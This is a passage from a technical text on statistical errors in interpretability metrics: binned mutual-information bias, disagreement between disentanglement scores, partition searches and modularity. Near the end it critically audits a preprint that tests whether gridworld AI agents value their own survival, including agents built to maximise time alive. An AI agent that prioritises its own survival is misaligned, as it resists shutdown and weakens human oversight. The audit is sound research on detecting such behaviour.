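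By the same limit, the smallest $K$ needed to compare two ten-bit strings is 1,023 for $p=1$, 5 for $p=10$, and 1 once $p$ reaches 1,023. So a narrow layer can support a complicated interaction if the decoder after it is complex enough.

These results describe what networks can represent, and the paper does not measure any trained network. Rank also does not measure interaction in the sense of $\Delta$. The sum $s+c$ has rank 2 but no interaction, while the product $sc$ has rank 1 and does have interaction.

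## Sampling error and disagreement between scores

The scores for the example layers came from exact probabilities. With a real network, an investigator must estimate those probabilities from a finite set of inputs, so a score has some error even if the groups of units were chosen in advance. Part of this error is random, and part is a bias that shifts the score in the same direction every time.

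### The bias in binned mutual information

The usual way to estimate the mutual information between two units is to sort each unit's activations into bins, count the inputs in each combination of bins, and put the observed frequencies into the formula. This estimate is too high on average. Suppose two units are independent fair bits and we observe only two inputs. A quarter of the time, both units change from the first input to the second, so each seems to determine the other and the estimate is 1 bit. Otherwise the estimate is 0. The average estimate is therefore 0.25 bits, although the true value is 0.

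For larger samples, the bias comes from the entropies. Chance makes some cells of the table fuller than others, so the distribution looks more concentrated than it is, and the estimated entropy of a variable with $r$ cells is too low by about $(r-1)/2N$ nats for $N$ inputs. If one unit has $a$ bins and the other has $b$, the joint table has $ab$ cells, and the bias of the mutual information is

$$\frac{(ab-1)-(a-1)-(b-1)}{2N\ln 2}=\frac{(a-1)(b-1)}{2N\ln 2}\ \text{bits}.$$

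Bâ (2026) derives this formula in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* and subtracts its value from the estimate. Without this correction, two independent units with 20 bins each appear to share 0.26 bits at $N=1{,}000$ and 0.026 bits at $N=10{,}000$.

The formula is only the first term of a series, and it becomes inaccurate when cells hold few inputs. With 1,000 inputs and 400 equally likely cells, each cell holds 2.5 inputs on average, and the true bias is about 0.29 bits.

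That small difference can make a significance test unreliable. If two units are independent and the sample is large, $2N$ times the estimate in nats follows a chi-square distribution with $(a-1)(b-1)$ degrees of freedom. For the 20-by-20 table with 1,000 inputs, only 5% of estimates should exceed 0.29 bits under this distribution. But the average estimate is about that high, so the test would wrongly classify roughly half of independent pairs as dependent. Bâ's simulations matched the chi-square distribution well, but they used 2-by-2 tables with at least 50 inputs, or 12.5 per cell. Bâ's advice that the correction hardly matters beyond 500 inputs also holds only for small tables.

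The bias also affects scores built from mutual information. Suppose the inputs vary in ten independent factors, each with ten equally common values, and each unit in a layer exactly copies a different factor. InfoM, which measures how much of a unit's information is about a single factor, should be 1. With 1,000 inputs, each unit appears to carry 0.06 bits of information about each of the nine other factors, and InfoM drops to about 0.85. With 10,000 inputs, it is 0.98.

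### Why binning fails for groups

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of units in a group. The table shows the bias that the formula predicts for independent groups.

| Groups compared | Cells in the table | Bias at N = 1,000 | Bias at N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit each, 2 bins | 2 × 2 | 0.0007 bits | 0.00007 bits |
| One unit each, 20 bins | 20 × 20 | 0.26 bits | 0.026 bits |
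| Two units each, 2 bins per unit | 4 × 4 | 0.006 bits | 0.0006 bits |
| Five units each, 2 bins per unit | 32 × 32 | 0.69 bits | 0.07 bits |
| Two units each, 20 bins per unit | 400 × 400 | 115 bits | 11.5 bits |

The values in the last row are impossible, because a group with 400 cells has at most 8.6 bits of entropy. The formula fails because 1,000 inputs leave at least 159,000 of the 160,000 cells empty. If all cells are equally likely, the real bias is about 6.7 bits at $N=1{,}000$, enough to make two independent groups appear to share most of their information, and about 4.0 bits at $N=10{,}000$. *Ranking by Dependence* (2012) replaces $(a-1)(b-1)$ with an effective number of degrees of freedom when some cells are empty, but no correction can recover much from a table this sparse. Reducing the bias to 0.1 bits would take over a million inputs.

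Using two bins per unit keeps the table small but discards most of the detail in the activations. For groups of more than a few units, the classifier estimates or kernel tests described earlier work better. A classifier also has sampling error, because it can memorise the combinations in its training data and make independent groups look dependent. Testing it on new inputs removes this error, but the estimate is then more likely to be too low.

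### Scores for pure noise

Scores that do not use mutual information can also be too high in small samples. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) tested several metrics on layers of random numbers unrelated to the factors. One was the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which pairs each factor with a different unit so that the correlations are as high as possible, then averages their absolute values. With half as many units as inputs and one factor per unit, MCC was 0.83. DCI disentanglement was also too high in small samples, though less so.

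Joshi and colleagues advise against MCC when there is more than one unit for every ten inputs. This advice is useful, but the ratio alone doesn't determine the size of the error. They also derive that the score for noise grows roughly as $\sqrt{2\ln m/N}$ for $m$ units and $N$ inputs. For 4,096 units and 400 inputs this is about 0.2, far below 0.83, although the ratio of units to inputs is much higher. The safest check, which they also recommend, is to score random numbers with the same number of units and inputs as the real layer and report that score too.

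Only the variance explained by regression ($R^2$) stayed near zero for noise in all their tests. They fitted the regression on 80% of the inputs and scored it on the rest. If a linear regression on $m$ noise units is fitted and scored on the same $N$ inputs, it explains $m/(N-1)$ of the variance on average, which is half of it for 500 units and 1,001 inputs.

Other errors remain even with more inputs. When Joshi and colleagues mixed five factors linearly, DCI disentanglement rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 units per factor to 0.80 with ten, although the extra units did not separate the factors any better. MCC approaches 1 as the factors become highly correlated, even when the layer mixes them. A difference in score between two layers may therefore reflect their widths or the choice of inputs.

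### Controlled tests of the metrics

*Measuring Disentanglement* tested metrics on artificial layers with eight factors and eight units. This made it possible to change one property at a time and know what the score should be.

In the noise test, each unit was $(1-\alpha)$ times its factor plus $\alpha$ times random noise, with $\alpha$ increasing from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. The test used 20,000 inputs and ten bins, and results were averaged over 100 random seeds. Most metrics gave 1 to the perfect layer and nearly 0 to pure noise, but some, such as DCI with a lasso, did not. Between these extremes, scores based on mutual information fell quickly, because even a little noise moves activations into neighbouring bins. A low MIG can therefore mean that the units are noisy, even if each carries a single factor. DCI was more robust, partly because its predictors learn to ignore noise.

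Do, Le and colleagues (2025) ran similar tests in *Fisher Information-based Metrics for Representation Learning* and found that pure noise still scored about 0.2 on JEMMIG, the variant of MIG that penalises mixing.

The mixing test gave each unit a share $1-\alpha$ of one factor and $\alpha$ of the next. At $\alpha=0.5$, each unit carries two factors equally, and the scores for the same layer differ widely. MIG is 0, DCI disentanglement is 0.67 if importance follows the weights, and Ridgeway and Mozer's modularity score is 0.86. MIG would also be 0 if every unit carried all eight factors equally, so it doesn't measure how severe the mixing is. The modularity score is too insensitive to milder mixing. Do and colleagues found that it stayed near 1 up to $\alpha=0.3$. With Gaussian factors, a unit at $\alpha=0.3$ carries about 1.34 bits of information about its main factor and 0.12 about the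 other. Squaring these numbers and averaging over the seven other factors gives a score of 0.999.

The third test kept one unit per factor but made the relation between them increasingly curved. Every layer deserved a perfect score, yet most metrics that used bins gave lower scores as the curvature increased. At the highest curvature, 97% of the inputs fall into the middle two of ten equally wide bins, and the measured information about a factor drops from 3.3 bits to about 1.1. Bins with equal numbers of inputs would avoid this error, because the curve never switches between rising and falling. Such bins are harder to use after a ReLU, because many activations may be exactly zero.

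DCI scores also depend on the choice of predictor. When two units held the sine and cosine of each angle, DCI with a lasso gave 0.8 for disentanglement and 0.6 for informativeness, while a random forest gave 1.0 for both. But a forest with poorly chosen settings can fit noise, which makes a layer look more mixed than it is. A DCI score is hard to interpret unless the reader knows which predictor was used and how it was tuned.

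To measure sampling error, the researchers computed each metric on the first 100, 1,000 and 10,000 inputs and compared the results with the score for all 100,000. Most metrics were reasonably close with 1,000 inputs. But even with 10,000, the FactorVAE metric and DCI with a random forest typically differed from the full-sample score by about 0.03, so a difference of 0.02 between two layers may be due to sampling error.

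Locatello and colleagues also found that scores were fairly stable with 10,000 labelled examples and much less so with 100. They rated the FactorVAE metric among the most efficient, but *Measuring Disentanglement* found that information-based metrics needed fewer inputs. The two studies measured different things. Locatello and colleagues checked whether a metric ranked models in the same order twice, which it can do even if every score is too high by the same amount.

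### Variation between training runs

More inputs give a more accurate score for one network, but another network trained in the same way may score quite differently. Locatello and colleagues trained six kinds of variational autoencoder at six penalty strengths, with 50 random seeds for each combination and data set. On average, the kind of model explained 37% of the variance in the scores, and kind and penalty strength together explained 59%. The remaining 41% came from the random seed, and a run with poor settings and a good seed often scored higher than one with good settings and a bad seed.

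Recent audits of interpretability benchmarks have found similar problems. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) examined 34 metrics for sparse autoencoders. For each metric, the researchers ranked four variants of the autoencoder separately for each of three training seeds. The rankings by reconstruction error were identical across seeds. For some versions of SCR and TPP, which test how well an autoencoder isolates concepts, the average rank correlation between seeds was between −0.20 and −0.33. These metrics therefore didn't consistently identify the best variant, though four variants are too few to show that the rankings were truly reversed.

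Individual scores can change while their average stays about the same. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) studied automatic interpretability scores, which rate explanations that a language model writes for individual features of a network. With one of these scores, using a different model to write the explanations would give a similar average but change which features ranked as the most interpretable. An investigator who plans to study the best-scoring units should therefore check that the same units score highest in a second sample.

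A layer can be consistent between training runs and still separate the factors poorly. In *Robust Disentanglement of a Few Factors at a Time*, Estermann, Marks and Yanik (2020) selected models with UDR, a score that needs no labels and is high if networks trained from different random starts learn similar units. In one case UDR was 0.899, but MIG was 0.198 and DCI disentanglement was 0.210. The networks had consistently learned the same few factors, those with the largest effect on the images, and missed the others.

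### How far the metrics agree

The largest comparison of metrics is also by Locatello and colleagues, who calculated the rank correlation between each pair of metrics on each of eight data sets. The correlation is 1 if both metrics put the models in the same order. Most of the metrics correlated strongly on dSprites and two of its variants, but only mildly on the other data sets. BetaVAE and FactorVAE agreed especially closely, as did MIG and DCI disentanglement. The modularity score was the main exception, with little consistent relation to the other metrics.

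Even closely related metrics can disagree about individual models. Locatello and colleagues show two models trained on Shapes3D that look about equally disentangled when one unit at a time is varied. The first had the higher MIG (0.66 versus 0.33), but the second had the higher DCI disentanglement (0.94 versus 0.77).

The choice of metric can change which model an investigator selects. Locatello and colleagues picked the training settings with the best score on one metric and tried them with a different random seed. The resulting model matched or beat a randomly chosen one 81.9% of the time when judged by the same metric on the same data set, but only 62.1% of the time when judged by a different metric. Chance would give about 50%. *Measuring Disentanglement* ranked 36 versions of β-VAE on each of two other image data sets and found that many pairs of metrics were weakly or even negatively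 correlated.

Some of the disagreement comes from how the metrics estimate the relation between units and factors. Several metrics first build a table of these relations and then summarise it in one number. MIG and SAP, whose formulas have the same form, agreed closely when Locatello and colleagues computed both from the same table. They agreed less when each used its usual table, because MIG's comes from mutual information and SAP's from a linear classifier. Locatello and colleagues recommend DCI's summary, ideally computed from two tables, one built with boosted trees (a predictor that combines many small decision trees) and one with mutual information. If the two results differ, the conclusion depends on the estimator.

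Random error can also make two metrics disagree. To estimate its size, an investigator can split the inputs in half, score every model on each half, and correlate the two sets of scores. If this correlation is $\rho$, the reliability of the score on the full sample is about $2\rho/(1+\rho)$. Two metrics with reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.9 should not correlate above $\sqrt{0.8\times0.9}$, or about 0.85, even if they measure the same property. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) used this method on six metrics of novelty and diversity in generated text. Every reliability was at least 0.984, so the metrics agreed only moderately because they measured different things, not because of noise.

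Agreement between metrics depends on the models being compared, so it is weaker evidence than it seems. MIG penalises copies and DCI disentanglement does not, so the duplicate layer scores 0 on MIG and 1 on DCI disentanglement. Locatello and colleagues' models rarely spread one factor over several otherwise clean units, so this difference seldom affected their scores. Across a collection of wide layers with many copies, the two metrics could disagree sharply.

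Metrics can also share a blind spot. BetaVAE, FactorVAE, MIG and SAP with $R^2$ all give the XOR layer a perfect score, so the four scores together are no better evidence than one. Adding a metric that fails in a different way, such as UniBound, is more informative.

### A working routine

The investigator should use one set of inputs to choose the layer, the groups, the bins and the predictor's settings, another to train the predictor, and a third to compute the score. Related inputs, such as several views of one object or several words from one document, should go in the same set. Otherwise the predictor can succeed by recognising the object or document.

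A bootstrap estimates a score's sampling error. It draws a new sample of the same size from the test inputs, with replacement, and recomputes the score. Repeating this about 1,000 times shows how much the score would vary with different inputs. If the inputs are related, the investigator should resample whole objects or documents. Each bootstrap sample must come from the test set alone, because resampling before the split would put copies of the same input in both training and test data.

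The simplest bootstrap interval, the middle 95% of the recomputed scores, does not work for binned mutual information because resampling adds the same bias again. For two independent units with 20 bins each and 1,000 inputs, the true value is 0, but the original estimate averages 0.29 bits and the bootstrap estimates average about 0.56. The whole interval would therefore usually lie above the original estimate, which is already too high. Doubling the original estimate and subtracting the bootstrap average removes most of the bias in this example, giving about 0.03 bits.

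A label-permutation test compares the score with chance by shuffling the labels across inputs and repeating the entire calculation, including the training of any predictor. All the labels of one input should move together, which preserves the correlations between factors and breaks only their link with the activations. If $k$ of $B$ shuffles score at least as high as the real labels, the p-value is $(k+1)/(B+1)$. To test independence between groups, the investigator shuffles one group's activations instead, as with HSIC. The shuffled scores have nearly the same bias as the real one, so the test remains valid for small samples where the chi-square test fails.

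A small p-value shows only that the units carry some information about the factors. Almost any trained layer will produce one, including the rotated layer if the score detects its information. To test whether the factors line up with single units, it is better to compare the layer with randomly rotated copies of itself, which keep all the information but change the axes.

**A claim about a training method needs several trained networks**, because the sample size is the number of networks, not the number of inputs each one receives. Permutation tests work here too. *Decodable but Not Accessible* (2026) compared 13 networks at three levels of disentanglement, with five, five and three seeds, and built its null distribution from all 72,072 possible ways of assigning the networks to those levels. With two methods and three networks per method, there are only 20 assignments, so a two-sided test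 cannot give a p-value below 0.1.

Detecting a small difference between two methods takes many more seeds than detecting a large one. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.08, detecting a true difference of 0.05 four times out of five takes about 40 networks per method.

A report of the result might read as follows, with invented numbers:

> We measured DCI disentanglement in the second hidden layer (64 units) with a random forest tuned on separate data. We trained the forest on 10,000 inputs and scored it on another 10,000, with all combinations of the six factors equally common. Five training seeds gave 0.58, 0.69, 0.72, 0.76 and 0.80 (mean 0.71, 95% interval across seeds 0.61 to 0.81). The bootstrap interval for each network was about ±0.02. No score exceeded 0.12 in 199 label shuffles per network (p = 0.005 for each). Held-out accuracy was above 0.95 for every factor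 except orientation, where it was 0.84.

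## Errors that come from the choice of partition

An accurate score can still mislead if it is computed for the wrong partition. Eight hidden units have $2^7-1=127$ bipartitions, of which 35 are balanced, with four units on each side. If any number of groups is allowed, there are 4,140 partitions. For 64 units, about $9\times10^{17}$ of the $9\times10^{18}$ bipartitions are balanced. An investigator must either fix one partition in advance or search for a good one, and the two approaches produce different errors.

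The simplest fixed partition puts the first half of the units in one group and the second half in the other. But hidden units have no natural order, since renumbering them along with their weights leaves the network's output unchanged. The two halves of the duplicate layer share 0 bits if we list its units as $h_1,h_2,h_3,h_4$, but 2 bits if we list them as $h_1,h_3,h_2,h_4$. When eight units form two groups of four, a split by position has a 1 in 35 chance of finding them.

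### The minimum information bipartition

Integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness, supplies the best-known way to search. Its measures compare the information in a whole system with the information in its separate parts, and the result depends on how the system is divided. The theory uses the division across which the parts are least integrated. The search itself has nothing to do with consciousness, and it works equally well for the mutual information between two groups of hidden units:

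$$(A^*,B^*)=\arg\min_{A,B}\frac{I(h_A;h_B)}{K(A,B)} .$$

The groups $A$ and $B$ together contain every unit, and $K$ is a normalising factor that compensates for their sizes. The minimum information bipartition is the pair $(A^*,B^*)$, and its score is $I(h_{A^*};h_{B^*})$ without the division by $K$.

Of the duplicate layer's seven bipartitions, the correct one has the least information shared between its two parts, 0 bits. In the XOR layer, the two parts share 1 bit under each of the three bipartitions, so the minimum is 1 bit.

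### Why group size matters

Without normalisation ($K=1$), the search for a partition tends to separate a single unit from the rest. *Information Integration In Large Brain Networks* (2017) notes that this often happens with one measure of integrated information.

Choosing the partition whose two groups share the least information can wrongly cut off a single unit, partly because the smaller group's entropy caps the shared information. Suppose a layer splits into two large groups that have 10 bits of entropy each and share 1 bit. One unit in the layer is active on 11% of inputs, so its entropy is 0.5 bits, and the other units determine it completely. That unit shares only 0.5 bits with the rest of the layer, so the raw minimum would separate it even though it depends most heavily on the other units. Dividing the shared information by the smaller group's entropy gives 1 for the single unit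 and 0.1 for the large groups, so the minimum then favors the split between the large groups.

Sampling error has a similar effect. If two independent Gaussian groups contain $p$ and $q$ units, the mutual information estimated from their covariances on $N$ inputs averages about

$$\frac{pq}{2N}\ \text{nats}.$$

Gaussian estimates of shared information are biased, as binned estimates are. With 64 independent units and 1,000 inputs, the two sides of a 32/32 split appear to share about 0.51 nats, while those of a 1/63 split appear to share only 0.03. Choosing the split with the lowest uncorrected estimate will therefore separate one unit from the rest, even though every split is equally good.

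The error can also hide real groups. If the 64 units form two independent groups of 32, the estimated information shared between the groups is still 0.51 nats. Splitting off a single unit gives a lower estimate whenever that unit truly shares less than about 0.48 nats with the rest. For Gaussian units, this means that the others explain less than about 62% of its variance. The search could therefore split off a unit that is strongly tied to its own group instead of separating the two independent groups.

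### What each normalisation costs

The usual normaliser is the entropy of the smaller group. Mediano, Seth and Barrett (2018), in *Measuring Integrated Information*, give the general form for $r$ groups $G_1,\dots,G_r$:

$$K=(r-1)\min_k H(h_{G_k}).$$

For continuous activations, $H$ is differential entropy, which depends on the scale of the units. A Gaussian unit with standard deviation $\sigma$ has an entropy of $\tfrac12\ln(2\pi e\sigma^2)$ nats. The entropy is 1.42 for $\sigma=1$, zero for $\sigma\approx0.24$ and negative below that. Rescaling a ReLU unit without changing the network's output can therefore change which partition is selected, and a normaliser near zero can make the ratio very large.

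Even with every unit scaled to $\sigma=1$, this normaliser reverses the sampling bias instead of removing it. For independent units, $K$ is 1.42 times the number of units in the smaller group, so the normalised noise is about $q/(2.84N)$, where $q$ is the size of the larger group. This noise is lowest for balanced splits.

Subtracting $pq/2N$ from each estimate works better on average, but the remaining random error is larger for balanced splits. The table compares the options for 64 independent Gaussian units and 1,000 inputs.

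| Score to minimise | 32/32 split | 1/63 split | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw mutual information | 0.51 | 0.03 | Cuts off single units |
| Divided by the smaller group's entropy | 0.011 | 0.022 | Favours balanced splits and depends on scale |
| Raw value minus $pq/2N$ | 0 ± 0.023 | 0 ± 0.006 | Chance lows are deepest for balanced splits |
| Raw value, balanced splits only | 0.51 | Excluded | Cannot find groups of unequal size |

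Mediano and colleagues compared six measures on simulated networks, including several with eight nodes, and searched only balanced bipartitions so they would not need a normaliser. They point out that normalisers can make results jump as a parameter changes smoothly, and can magnify numerical errors. One measure behaved erratically throughout their simulations, and more so when they searched all bipartitions.

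Restricting the search to balanced splits can cause serious errors when measuring factors. Suppose a layer has two units that copy the shape and four that copy the colour. The correct partition shares 0 bits, but any 3/3 split puts at least one colour unit on each side, so the lowest available score is 1 bit. The search would therefore classify a perfectly separated layer as entangled. The restriction also does little to reduce the computation needed for large layers. Mediano and colleagues state that the computation needed to search balanced bipartitions grows as $n^2$, but there are $\tfrac12\binom{n}{n/2}$ of them, a number that roughly quadruples with every two units added.

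The six measures that Mediano and colleagues collected were originally defined with different ways of choosing the partition. Two used the partition with the lowest normalised value, one used the partition with the lowest unnormalised value, and three put every node in its own part, so they needed no search. Two published values may therefore differ because of the partition rather than the measure.

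A fast exact search exists for the unnormalised problem. The mutual information between a group and the remaining units is submodular, meaning that for any two groups $A$ and $B$, its values satisfy

$$F(A)+F(B)\ge F(A\cup B)+F(A\cap B),$$

where $F(A)$ is the information that $A$ shares with all units outside it. *Efficient Algorithms for Searching the Minimum Information Partition in Integrated Information Theory* (2017) describes Queyranne's algorithm, which uses this property to find the best bipartition in a time that grows as the cube of the number of units. For 64 units, that is in the region of 260,000 steps. But dividing by the smaller group's entropy destroys submodularity, so the algorithm is exact only for the version of the problem that favours single units. The paper calls it an open question whether and how to normalise.

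Another way to search is to use clustering methods to generate a few candidate partitions and then choose the one with the least shared information. Mediano and colleagues describe work that did this for networks with hundreds of nodes, using methods such as graph modularity and spectral clustering. If the clustering methods miss the best partition, the search will miss it too.

### High modularity in random networks

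Graph modularity $Q$, the score that rewards similarity within groups beyond what is expected, can be high when there are no groups. Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral, in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, studied graphs in which every pair of nodes has the same probability $p$ of being linked. With 200 nodes and $p=0.02$, such a graph has about 400 links. A random division into seven equal groups puts about 8 links inside each group. But there are so many possible divisions that one can typically find seven groups with about 36 internal links each. Its modularity is

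$$Q\approx\frac{7\times36}{400}-\frac17=0.49 .$$

The duplicate layer, which is perfectly separated, scores 0.50. Under a common rule of thumb, values above 0.3 or 0.4 are clear evidence of groups, and this graph would pass.

For a random graph with $S$ nodes, Guimerà and colleagues propose the approximation

$$Q_{\max}\approx\left(1-\frac{2}{\sqrt S}\right)\left(\frac{2}{pS}\right)^{2/3},$$

where $pS$ is the average number of links per node. For 200 nodes, it gives 0.54 with 4 links per node and 0.18 with 20. The danger is therefore greatest in sparse graphs, such as those that remain after someone prunes most of a network's weights. The spread of links across nodes matters too. According to *Partitioning and modularity of graphs with arbitrary degree distribution*, chance modularity in random graphs scales with $\langle\sqrt k\rangle/\langle k\rangle$, where $k$ is a node's number of links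 and the angle brackets denote averages. A fair comparison graph should therefore have the same links per node as the real one.

Similarity matrices built from activations are dense, which lowers the chance score but doesn't eliminate it. By a rough calculation, a search over partitions of 64 independent units can reach a $Q$ somewhat below 0.1 from chance correlations alone. Recording more inputs does not reduce this score, because the correlations all shrink together and rescaling the matrix restores them.

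### Merged groups

Searching for the highest $Q$ can also miss obvious groups. Fortunato and Barthélemy, in *Resolution limit in community detection*, consider 30 groups of five nodes. Every node is linked to all the others in its group, and single links join the groups in a ring. Giving each group its own cluster gives a $Q$ of 0.876, but merging neighbouring groups in pairs raises it to 0.888.

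The term for expected similarity causes this. Merging two groups raises $Q$ whenever there are more links between them than expected by chance. The expected number is $d_id_j/2L$ for groups whose nodes have $d_i$ and $d_j$ link ends in a graph of $L$ links. Here each group has 22 link ends and the graph has 330 links, so the expected number is $22^2/660$, or 0.73, and a single link between two groups is enough for merging them to raise $Q$. The expected number falls as the graph grows, which makes one link between two groups look increasingly significant. Fortunato and Barthélemy conclude that the method may merge groups with fewer than about $\sqrt{L/2}$ internal links, even if only one link joins them. In the ring, each group has 10 internal links, which is below the threshold of 12.8.

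*The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts* (Good, de Montjoye and Clauset, 2009) shows that some dense weighted networks are not subject to modularity's resolution limit. If the connections between groups are spread evenly, each pair of groups has about as much similarity as expected, and merging them never raises modularity. A layer of hidden units could meet this condition, but sampling error alone can make the measured connections uneven enough for the limit to apply.

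Suppose 20 independent factors each have three identical units, and an investigator computes correlations from 1,000 inputs. Units for different factors have a true correlation of zero, but their sample correlations average about 0.025 in absolute value. The similarities in one group's rows then sum to about 10.3, and the whole matrix sums to about 206. The expected similarity between two groups is $10.3^2/206$, or about 0.52, spread over nine pairs of units, so merging the groups raises $Q$ if the absolute value of their estimated correlation exceeds about 0.057. About 7% of the 190 pairs of factors, or 13 pairs, would exceed that by chance, and the highest-scoring partition would combine independent factors.

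A resolution parameter $\gamma$ changes the size of group that the method can detect:

$$Q_\gamma=\sum_g\left(e_g-\gamma a_g^2\right).$$

As before, $e_g$ is the similarity inside a group and $a_g$ is the total in its units' rows. Setting $\gamma$ above 1 discourages merging, but Kumpula, Saramäki and colleagues, in *Limited resolution in complex network community detection with Potts model approach*, found no principle for choosing its value in advance. If some groups are large and others small, there may be no good value. *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection* (2011) finds that the method also breaks up large groups, and that it seems basically impossible to avoid both errors at once. Factors in a network can occupy groups of different sizes, so this problem applies to hidden units too.

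### Many partitions with nearly the same score

Even when the correct partition has the highest score, others may come very close. Good and colleagues calculate that in a network of $k$ equal and sparsely connected groups, merging two groups lowers $Q$ by at most $2/k^2$, or 0.005 for 20 groups. If those 20 groups are connected in a chain, there are $2^{19}$ (about 524,000) ways to merge neighbours, and denser connections allow many more. The number of high-scoring alternatives therefore grows as the network becomes more modular. Good and colleagues expect the problem to be worse in most weighted networks.

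A large number of near-equal partitions would matter little if they differed only in details. To measure the difference between partitions $C$ and $C'$, Good and colleagues use the variation of information,

$$VI(C,C')=H(C,C')-I(C;C'),$$

which treats each partition as a variable that takes a group label for a randomly chosen unit. It is 0 for identical partitions. For the two partitions $\{h_1,h_2\},\{h_3,h_4\}$ and $\{h_1,h_3\},\{h_2,h_4\}$ of the duplicate layer, knowing a unit's group in one tells nothing about its group in the other, so the distance is 2 bits.

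One study sampled many high-scoring partitions of a bacterium's chemical reaction network, which has 482 nodes, and then merged all but the nine largest groups in each partition into one. If the partitions had disagreed mainly about small groups, this merging would have sharply reduced the average distance between them. The distance fell by 0.05%, compared with 13% in a random graph with the same links per node. The partitions of the real network disagreed about the largest groups, which researchers would be most likely to interpret.

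A single run of a clustering algorithm on a layer of hidden units may be unreliable. The algorithm of Lange and colleagues, for instance, ends with a random search and keeps the best partition it finds. A second run could return a different partition with a $Q$ that differs only in the third decimal place. An investigator who looked at only one of these partitions might base an explanation on groups that the other doesn't contain.

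### Choosing and scoring on the same inputs

When an investigator keeps the best of many noisy scores, that score is partly due to luck. For eight independent Gaussian units and 100 inputs, the two halves of a typical balanced split appear to share 0.08 nats, but the lowest of the 35 estimates would be around 0.05. The split with that estimate would average 0.08 on a second set of 100 inputs, because it is no different from the others.

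This error is opposite in direction to the estimator's bias. Small samples raise the estimated information between any two groups, while selection lowers the estimate for the chosen pair. The two effects need not cancel, so the final estimate may be too high or too low. With $Q$, chance and selection both raise the score. Guimerà and colleagues' random graph is an extreme case. The best of its enormous number of possible divisions has 36 links per group, though any single division is unlikely to.

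Researchers can also introduce selection through choices that don't look like a search. If they try several numbers of groups, similarity measures or cutoffs for silent units, and report the combination with the clearest groups, the effect is the same as examining more partitions.

### Checking a partition

The most reliable protection is to repeat every step applied to the real activations, including the choice of the number of groups, on each null data set, and then compare the best real score with the best null scores. Comparing the winning partition's score with the average score of random partitions is not enough, because only the winning partition was found by searching for a high score.

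The right null depends on the score. Shuffling each unit's activations separately across inputs removes all dependence between units. For $Q$, the shuffled data represent a layer without groups, so a real score within the shuffled range is no evidence of grouping. For shared information, they represent perfect independence, so the hoped-for result is a minimum near the shuffled values. To test whether a low minimum is special to the original units, one can rotate the activations at random and search again. Rotation keeps all the information in the layer but removes any alignment between groups and single units. If the rotated copies reach equally low minima, the division found among the original units is not special. This test needs more care with Gaussian activations, because rotating independent Gaussian units of equal variance leaves them independent. For clustering by weights, the shuffled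 networks of Filan and colleagues serve as a null, since they go through the same clustering as the original.

Scoring the chosen partition on held-out inputs removes the effect of selection. For the eight independent units above, the estimate would return to about 0.08 nats, and subtracting $pq/2N=16/200=0.08$ would bring it close to the true value of zero. Applying the same subtraction to the selected score would give about −0.03.

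Held-out data do not show whether another partition would have done as well. To check this, the investigator can repeat the search on resampled inputs and from different random starts, and report the variation of information between the resulting partitions. A table of how often each pair of units falls in the same group is also useful, since some pairs may stay together in every run while others do not. Good and colleagues suggest combining information across many high-scoring partitions for a similar reason. With only eight units, a computer can score all 127 bipartitions instead of sampling them, and the report can include every score.

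### An audit: entropy in a quantum Boltzmann machine

A result can depend on both the partition and the quantity measured across it. For example, the preprint *Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents* (Altman, 2026) proposes a test for whether an AI agent values its own survival as an end or only as a means. The test divides eight hidden units into two fixed halves and treats the entropy of one half as a measure of how inseparable the two halves are.

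The agents move around a 10 by 10 grid that contains a goal and a shutdown trap. Type A agents maximise the time they stay alive. Type B agents maximise a task reward, which staying alive helps them earn. Each run has 100 steps, and seven numbers describe each step, including position, reward and whether the agent is alive. Altman feeds these numbers into a quantum Boltzmann machine, which has visible units for the data and hidden units. The joint state of the hidden units is a density matrix, the quantum counterpart of a table of joint probabilities. The calculation runs on an ordinary computer, and "quantum" refers only to the mathematics.

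The hypothesis is that Type A agents produce higher entropy in the first four hidden units. In the main experiment, with 30 runs per type, average entropy was 0.381 higher for Type A. The full test, which adds several other criteria, classified every agent type correctly. When Altman varied the weight an agent placed on survival in 11 steps, the entropy correlated with that weight at 0.934.

The size of the gap varies greatly between experiments in the preprint:

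| Experiment | Entropy gap, Type A minus Type B |
|---|---|
| Main result | 0.381 |
| Later rerun with nominally the same settings | 0.577 |
| Comparison with other models, 100 runs per type | 0.241 |
| Test of layer sizes, 8 hidden units | 0.038 |
| Test of grid sizes, 10 × 10 | 0.863 |
| Test of grid sizes, 50 × 50 | 0.003 |
| One-dimensional corridor, without retraining | −0.035 |

Altman reports these discrepancies and several failures. Between 40% and 75% of agents built to mimic Type A passed as Type A, as did 40% of a group of high-entropy control agents. The test did not transfer to the corridor. With more than ten hidden units, the preprint uses an approximation that reduces the entropy to zero. Altman concludes that the method is not ready for deployment but that the main result holds within its setting.

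Altman finds a substantial positive gap only for the quantum model, but the table lists entropy for that model and average activations for the rest. The difference between the quantum model and the others may therefore come from the statistic rather than the model.

A more basic problem concerns what the entropy measures. *The argument that follows is a derivation from the formula printed in the preprint, and Altman does not make it.* For a visible pattern $v$, the formula for the energy of the hidden units, called the Hamiltonian, is

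$$H(v)=-\sum_j a_j(v)\,h_j-\Gamma\sum_j\sigma^x_j .$$

Here $a_j(v)$ is the input that unit $j$ receives from the visible units, plus a bias. The operator $\sigma^x_j$ flips unit $j$ between its two states, and $\Gamma$ sets the strength of the flipping. The preprint does not define $h_j$ as an operator, but the usual choice is the Pauli-z operator $\sigma^z_j$, which has the value +1 in one state of the unit and −1 in the other.

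Every term in this formula involves a single hidden unit. No term contains two of them, such as $\sigma^z_j\sigma^z_k$, so the energy of one unit doesn't depend on the state of another. Terms for different units commute, and the density matrix $\rho(v)=e^{-\beta H(v)}/Z(v)$, where $\beta$ is the inverse temperature and $Z(v)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1, becomes a product:

$$\rho(v)=\rho_1(v)\otimes\rho_2(v)\otimes\cdots\otimes\rho_8(v).$$

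This is the quantum version of independence. Writing $S(\cdot)$ for the von Neumann entropy, the counterpart of ordinary entropy for a density matrix, the mutual information between any two groups is

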